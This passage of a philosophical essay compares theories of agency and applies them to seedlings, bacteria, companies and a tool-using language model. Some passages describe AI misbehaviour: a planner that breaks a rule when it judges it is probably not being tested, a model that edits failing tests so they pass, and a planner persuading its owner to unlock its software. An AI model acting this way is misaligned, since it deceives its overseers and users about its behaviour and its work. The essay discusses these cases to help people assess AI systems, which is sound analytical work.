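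Demski argues that evidence of this kind is generally hard to extend to agents because they can break patterns that would otherwise be robust, often deliberately. Suppose a planner would gain 1 by breaking a rule unobserved and lose 50 by breaking it in a test. If it assigns probability p to being in a test, it breaks the rule when 1 − p is greater than 50p, that is, when p is below 1/51 (about 2%). A thousand clean results from tests in which p was higher are almost no evidence of what the planner does when it is nearly certain that nobody is checking. The tests are much more informative if the planner can't tell them from ordinary use, or if investigators can read its estimate of p from its internal activity.

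Demski holds that a safety technique is only as good as the argument for it, and that whoever makes the argument has to keep track of its assumptions. He doesn't require a proof of absolute safety, which he regards as impossible. For the planning thermostat, the argument might rest on a fresh test of the chosen schedule, a physical limit on the heater, and a lock that stops the device from rewriting its software. Each of these replaces an assumption about the planner's motives with one an engineer can check. The lock also makes self-trust less important, although a planner that can talk to its owner may still persuade her to open it.

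## Handling cases on which the tests disagree

Applying all of these tests to one system will often give mixed results. This matters little for a thermostat, because we know how it works, but it matters more for systems that people argue about, such as a seedling on a windowsill, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, a company setting its prices, or a language model that a user has asked to repair software that fails its automatic tests. The model can edit files and run programs.

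### Four mixed results

| System | Optimises | Searches internally | Represents | Goal attribution helps prediction | Endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedling | Yes, for light | No | Barely, if at all | Little more than a simple rule does | Yes, by someone who can't see the light |
| Bacterium | Yes, for sugar | No | Disputed | Little more than a simple rule does | Yes, by someone who can't measure the sugar |
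| Company | Usually, for profit | Yes, if its managers are part of it | Yes, in its accounts | Yes, unless its departments conflict | For profit, by someone who knows the market less well |
| Language model with tools | Yes, on tasks it can do | Yes in its written reasoning, unclear within one step | Probably | Usually, but the exact goal is uncertain | Task by task |

The seedling passes Flint's test, because its shoot bends back towards the window after someone turns the pot. A hormone collects on the shaded side of the shoot and makes the cells there grow longer, which tips the shoot towards the light without the seedling comparing directions first. Shoots respond mainly to blue light, so a seedling between a weak blue lamp and a strong red one would probably bend towards the blue, even if the red would feed it better. The rule "bend towards blue light" predicts this, but the goal "get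 as much useful light as possible" doesn't. Still, someone who had to choose a direction for the shoot without seeing the window would do well to copy the seedling, as a lost walker might follow a stream.

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it facing in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is rising, so its runs towards the sugar last longer and it gradually gets closer. This is control in Demski's sense, because the bacterium can't take back a wrong turn. Whether it represents the sugar depends on the theory. On Millikan's theory, its internal state has content because that kind of state helped its ancestors find food, while Bielecka and Miłkowski think this kind of tracking needs no representation. *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food, so a rule about chemicals predicts its movements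 better than assuming that its goal is to feed.

The company's managers compare possible prices before they choose one. If we treated the managers as outside advisers, the company would do no searching. We can predict its prices well by assuming that it wants profit, as long as its departments work together. But if the sales department earns bonuses for volume while the finance department protects profit margins, the company may cut a price in March and raise it again in April. We can predict this better by assigning each department its own goal. A customer who agrees that the prices serve the goal of profit may still wish they were lower, in which case she gives them control endorsement but not absolute endorsement.

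The language model's results on the tests of agency depend on its training and the tools it is given. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a model trained only to reproduce the distribution of human text is not goal-directed, but developers typically make it so by training it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. With tools, the model can try a repair, run the software's tests and try another repair, so the system as a whole searches even if the network doesn't search within a single step. If the model edits a test that it can't get the software to pass, "it wants the tests to pass" predicts its behaviour better than "it wants the software to work". A user might endorse its repairs as a way to pass the tests, but should wait until somebody has tried the software before endorsing them as a way to make it work.

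These results don't contradict each other. A system can reach a target without comparing options, and its choices can be worth copying for a goal it doesn't have. The results conflict only if we want a single answer to whether each system is an agent, and people do give such answers. In the comments on *We are confused about agency*, a reader asked the author to classify a list of systems. The author answered that Amazon, an ant swarm and Claude were agents, evolution was not, and a thermostat was a very weak agent or none at all. They thought the idea of agency was only sometimes useful for the United Kingdom.

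### One kind, or several capacities

Some researchers think agency is a single kind of thing that nobody has defined properly yet, and that the tests disagree because each captures only part of it. The best argument for this view is that the current theory, expected utility maximisation, has the kind of anomalies that often come before a better theory. A commenter on *We are confused about agency* compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when equations that used space and time made accurate predictions even though physicists didn't understand space and time.

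The post argues, with about 65% confidence, that "confused" is the wrong description. It compares agency to biological life, which has common principles, such as evolution, but many different mechanisms. Its author replied to the commenter that there is no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. Another commenter used the same comparison to argue the opposite, that a field can lack fundamental concepts without its members noticing. A biologist in 1900, for example, knew about evolution but not about the networks in which genes switch one another on and off. The warning is fair, but it doesn't tell an assessor what to do before the better theory arrives. The post gives more useful advice, to identify the particular confusion that affects safety, such as confusion about what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it.

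Another view is that agency is a bundle of capacities that can occur separately and to different degrees. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven: representation, goal-directedness, assigning expected values to possible actions, decision-making, planning, learning, and autonomy. They describe each system by a profile of these capacities instead of placing it on a single scale. A sponge larva can't plan, but it can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a place to settle on a reef. A robotic vacuum cleaner can learn a map of a room. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent, as long as we keep its limitations in mind.

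People already separate these capacities, which supports this view. A navigation app can plan a route without wanting to reach the destination, and a patient in a coma may have wishes that only her doctors can carry out. With the language model, the user supplies the goal, the model supplies the plan and the tools carry it out, so a test of the model alone could miss what all three can do together.

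The main objection to the bundle view is that the capacities depend on one another. For example, a system needs some idea of its goal to know what information to look for, and training a system to plan well might give it goals of its own. Chai and Railton themselves call the seven capacities a connected "functional kind", because together they let a system pursue a goal over time and as conditions change. The bundle view therefore needs a test of the whole system as well as a list of its capacities.

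People also disagree about which capacities are essential. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how actions lead to outcomes, and to adapt when those relationships change. A thermostat that keeps following its rule after someone replaces the heater with a cooler fails the last condition. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) requires an agent to develop new goals while pursuing its original ones, as a capuchin monkey does when it learns from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone. Chai and Railton note that people usually set an AI system's final goal at present, but a system that sets its own subgoals may still meet this condition.

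### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no system is an agent independently of how we describe it. They start with four conditions, adapted mainly from work by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

- An agent has a boundary. But a person using a stick could be an agent with or without the stick.
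- It is the source of its actions. A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over is not, while a bird flapping its wings is. But a causal test such as Kenton's can find an agent with one set of variables and none with another.
- It has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C could have the goal of doing exactly that, so we need a further principle to exclude trivial goals.
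- It adapts. But if a system always responds to the same input in the same way, we can call it adaptive because its output changes with its input, or fixed because its rule never changes.

They call this set of choices a reference frame. The four cases support their argument, because the company searches only if we count its managers as part of it. Similarly, a single seedling may keep bending towards the wrong lamp, while a population of plants could evolve a better response over many generations.

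However, Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, and their examples don't show that it is. A commenter on *We are confused about agency* pointed out that the bonds within a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor. Far more information also flows within a brain than between two people writing comments to each other. These differences exist however we describe them, and they make some boundaries better than others.

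Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a formal definition of a frame, let alone conversion rules. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest choosing the one that predicts or explains best. With that rule, their view is close to Dennett's, and an assessor can compare frames by testing their predictions.

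### Whether agency is a natural kind

A natural kind, such as gold, is a category that reflects how the world is divided, not only what interests us. Some people who write about AI safety deny that agency is a natural kind, and compare it to personal identity as Derek Parfit understood it. Parfit held that once we know how a person's mental states are connected over time, there is no further fact about whether she is still the same person. Similarly, once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be no further fact about whether it is an agent.

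These writers worry that people who think agency has an essence will expect every agent to develop towards an ideal form, usually a maximiser of expected utility. The usual argument is that others can exploit any agent that falls short of this ideal. Suppose a company has no preference between an office in Leeds and one in Bristol, even if the Leeds office comes with a car park. A dealer might persuade it to swap Leeds with the car park for Bristol, and then Bristol for Leeds without the car park, leaving it worse off. But the company can avoid this without ranking the two cities if it refuses to give up what it has for anything it doesn't strictly prefer. So the threat of exploitation does not by itself force the company to become a utility maximiser.

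The best reply is that a category can be natural without having a sharp boundary. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda compares agency to viscosity, a fluid's resistance to flowing. Honey, water and milk all have viscosity although they are made of different molecules, and there is no exact number of molecules at which a substance becomes a fluid. Physicists still treat viscosity as natural because they need the concept to explain how fluids behave. If agency is like viscosity, we should expect some borderline cases, and the seedling may be one. The reply depends on whether some science needs the concept of agency, and Fulda argues that biology does.

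### Agents that maintain themselves

Fulda compares two biological accounts that base agency on something other than optimisation or endorsement. He associates one of them, the organisational account, with Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio. On this account, the parts of a living system produce and maintain one another ("closure of constraints"). In a cell, for example, the membrane holds in the enzymes that help to make new membrane. A living system is an agent if it also regulates its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain this organisation. A bacterium does this when it uses its flagellum, a rotating filament, to swim towards food. The system's goal is to maintain itself, and an activity that doesn't contribute to this has failed. Flames and hurricanes are also self-organising, but they lack closure of constraints.

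The ecological account, which Fulda takes from Denis Walsh, describes an agent by its goals, its repertoire of possible responses, and its affordances, the features of its situation that help or hinder it in reaching its goals. It leaves out how the system works inside. The bacterium swims towards sugar because it needs nourishment and sugar provides it. If the sugar had been elsewhere, or if one of the bacterium's chemical pathways had failed, the bacterium would have used another response from its repertoire. A list of causes explains how the movement came about, but Fulda argues that it treats the bacterium's success in reaching food as incidental.

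The organisational account shows how agency fits into the physical world, but it is a poor theory of goals. An animal can fail to catch an insect, or be slightly too warm, without ceasing to exist, so its goals can't all be conditions of its survival. The ecological account explains what an agent would do in other circumstances but not what makes this behaviour physically possible, and it defines its three main concepts in terms of one another. Fulda proposes combining the accounts by identifying agents from their behaviour and then using the organisational account to explain how living systems produce it. This seems right, but the ecological account isn't enough to predict behaviour. Under that account, *E. coli* makes a mistake when it swims towards a useless chemical, but we need to know the mechanism to predict when this will happen.

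The organisational account excludes thermostats, guided missiles and present language models, because people or other machines build and maintain them. A company is a harder case, because it recruits and trains replacements for its staff, but living people do all of this work. The ecological account has no strict boundary, though Fulda excludes thermostats and missiles because their designers set their goals. The ecological definition of a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from, so this exclusion needs a separate argument. A language model with tools might be a borderline case, because it has many possible responses and chooses among them according to its situation. A system that either account excludes can still be dangerous. A guided missile, for example, doesn't have to maintain itself to hit its target.

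### Agents made of agents

A company also raises the question of how an agent can consist of other agents. *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematical theory in which both the whole and its parts count as agents. Richard Ngo outlined one attempt, his coalitional theory, in 2025. He treats an agent as a group of cooperating and competing subagents, which in turn consist of smaller subagents.

Ngo argues that expected utility theory is a poor way to combine agents. Suppose two departments share a budget of $1 million, and each values every extra dollar as much as the last. Let x be the first department's share of the budget. If the company gives the departments' utilities weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it maximises 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x, so the first department gets everything. With equal weights, the sum is always 0.5, so every division of the money is equally good. Ngo prefers procedures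 that the subagents have no reason to cheat on, such as letting one department divide the budget and the other choose a share.

A commenter replied that the example depends on the value of money staying constant. If each department's utility is the square root of its budget, equal weights lead to an equal split. That is correct, but a department could still exaggerate its needs to get a larger weight, which is the problem Ngo's procedures address.

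A broader objection is that some agents have no subagents. A simple chess program, for example, searches through moves using one fixed way of evaluating positions. Ngo accepts that the division into subagents has to end somewhere, and suggests that the last parts are those with very simple tasks, such as picking up a cup. But a coalition can also work so well that its parts no longer matter for prediction. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms, yet it behaves like a single animal. The theory is therefore most useful where parts visibly conflict, as the company's departments do. It is still a sketch, and it is an open question whether large neural networks contain subagents of this kind. If they do, one part may resist changes that the rest would accept. *Coalitional agency*, another of Ngo's posts, discusses Nick Bostrom's argument that a wide range of agents will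 try to preserve their goals because this helps to achieve them.

### Asking what a system cares for

In *What, if not agency?* (2025), Demski explains the views of his colleague Sahil, who thinks AI developers should aim for something other than agency. An agent in the usual sense thrives almost anywhere, while technology has "co-agency" if it helps almost any user thrive. The essay compares an agent to a robot superhero that fixes everything, and co-agency to a robotic suit that makes its wearer the superhero.

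Sahil also describes people as part of networks of care. When someone gets an infection, her immune system responds first, then perhaps she does, then her family and her doctor. We don't need to decide which parts of this network are agents to ask whether it deals with the infection. On this view, AI is dangerous when it is indifferent, meaning that someone's concern doesn't affect what the system does. This covers both a system that knows what people value but doesn't act on it and a person who uses AI carelessly.

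Sahil expects strong self-protection to develop later than other AI capabilities, because caring for oneself depends on one's physical form. A person simulated on a computer would try to keep her simulated body at the right temperature, even though her survival depended on the processor's temperature. Demski is sceptical, because someone could tell the simulated person about the processor. A commenter added that developers could give an AI system readings of its processor's temperature and train it to keep them within limits. These replies show that AI systems could in principle overcome the obstacle, but not how soon they will. An assessor should therefore test for self-protection directly.

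### Choosing the next test

Each view would lead an assessor to do something different with the language model that repairs software:

| View | What the assessor would do |
|---|---|
| A single kind, not yet defined | Treat every verdict as provisional, and record results that the current theory can't explain |
| A bundle of capacities | Test planning, learning and the rest separately, then test the model and its tools together |
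| Relative to a frame | State the boundary and variables with each verdict, and repeat the test with others |
| Not a natural kind | Stop asking whether it is an agent, and describe how it makes decisions |
| Organisational account | Check whether it repairs, copies or pays for itself |
| Ecological account | Change its opportunities and see whether it finds another way to the same result |
| Coalitional theory | Look for goals that conflict, and find out which one prevails |
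| Networks of care | Ask whose concerns affect what it does, and who can step in when it ignores them |

Most of these steps are compatible, so the assessor can start from the decision she has to make without first settling the philosophical dispute. If the user only wants to know whether to accept one repair, trying the software matters more than finding out whether the model searches internally. If he wants to leave the model running overnight with access to the company's servers, the model's goals and its ability to find new plans matter much more. She should also test the model together with those servers, because access to them changes what it can do.
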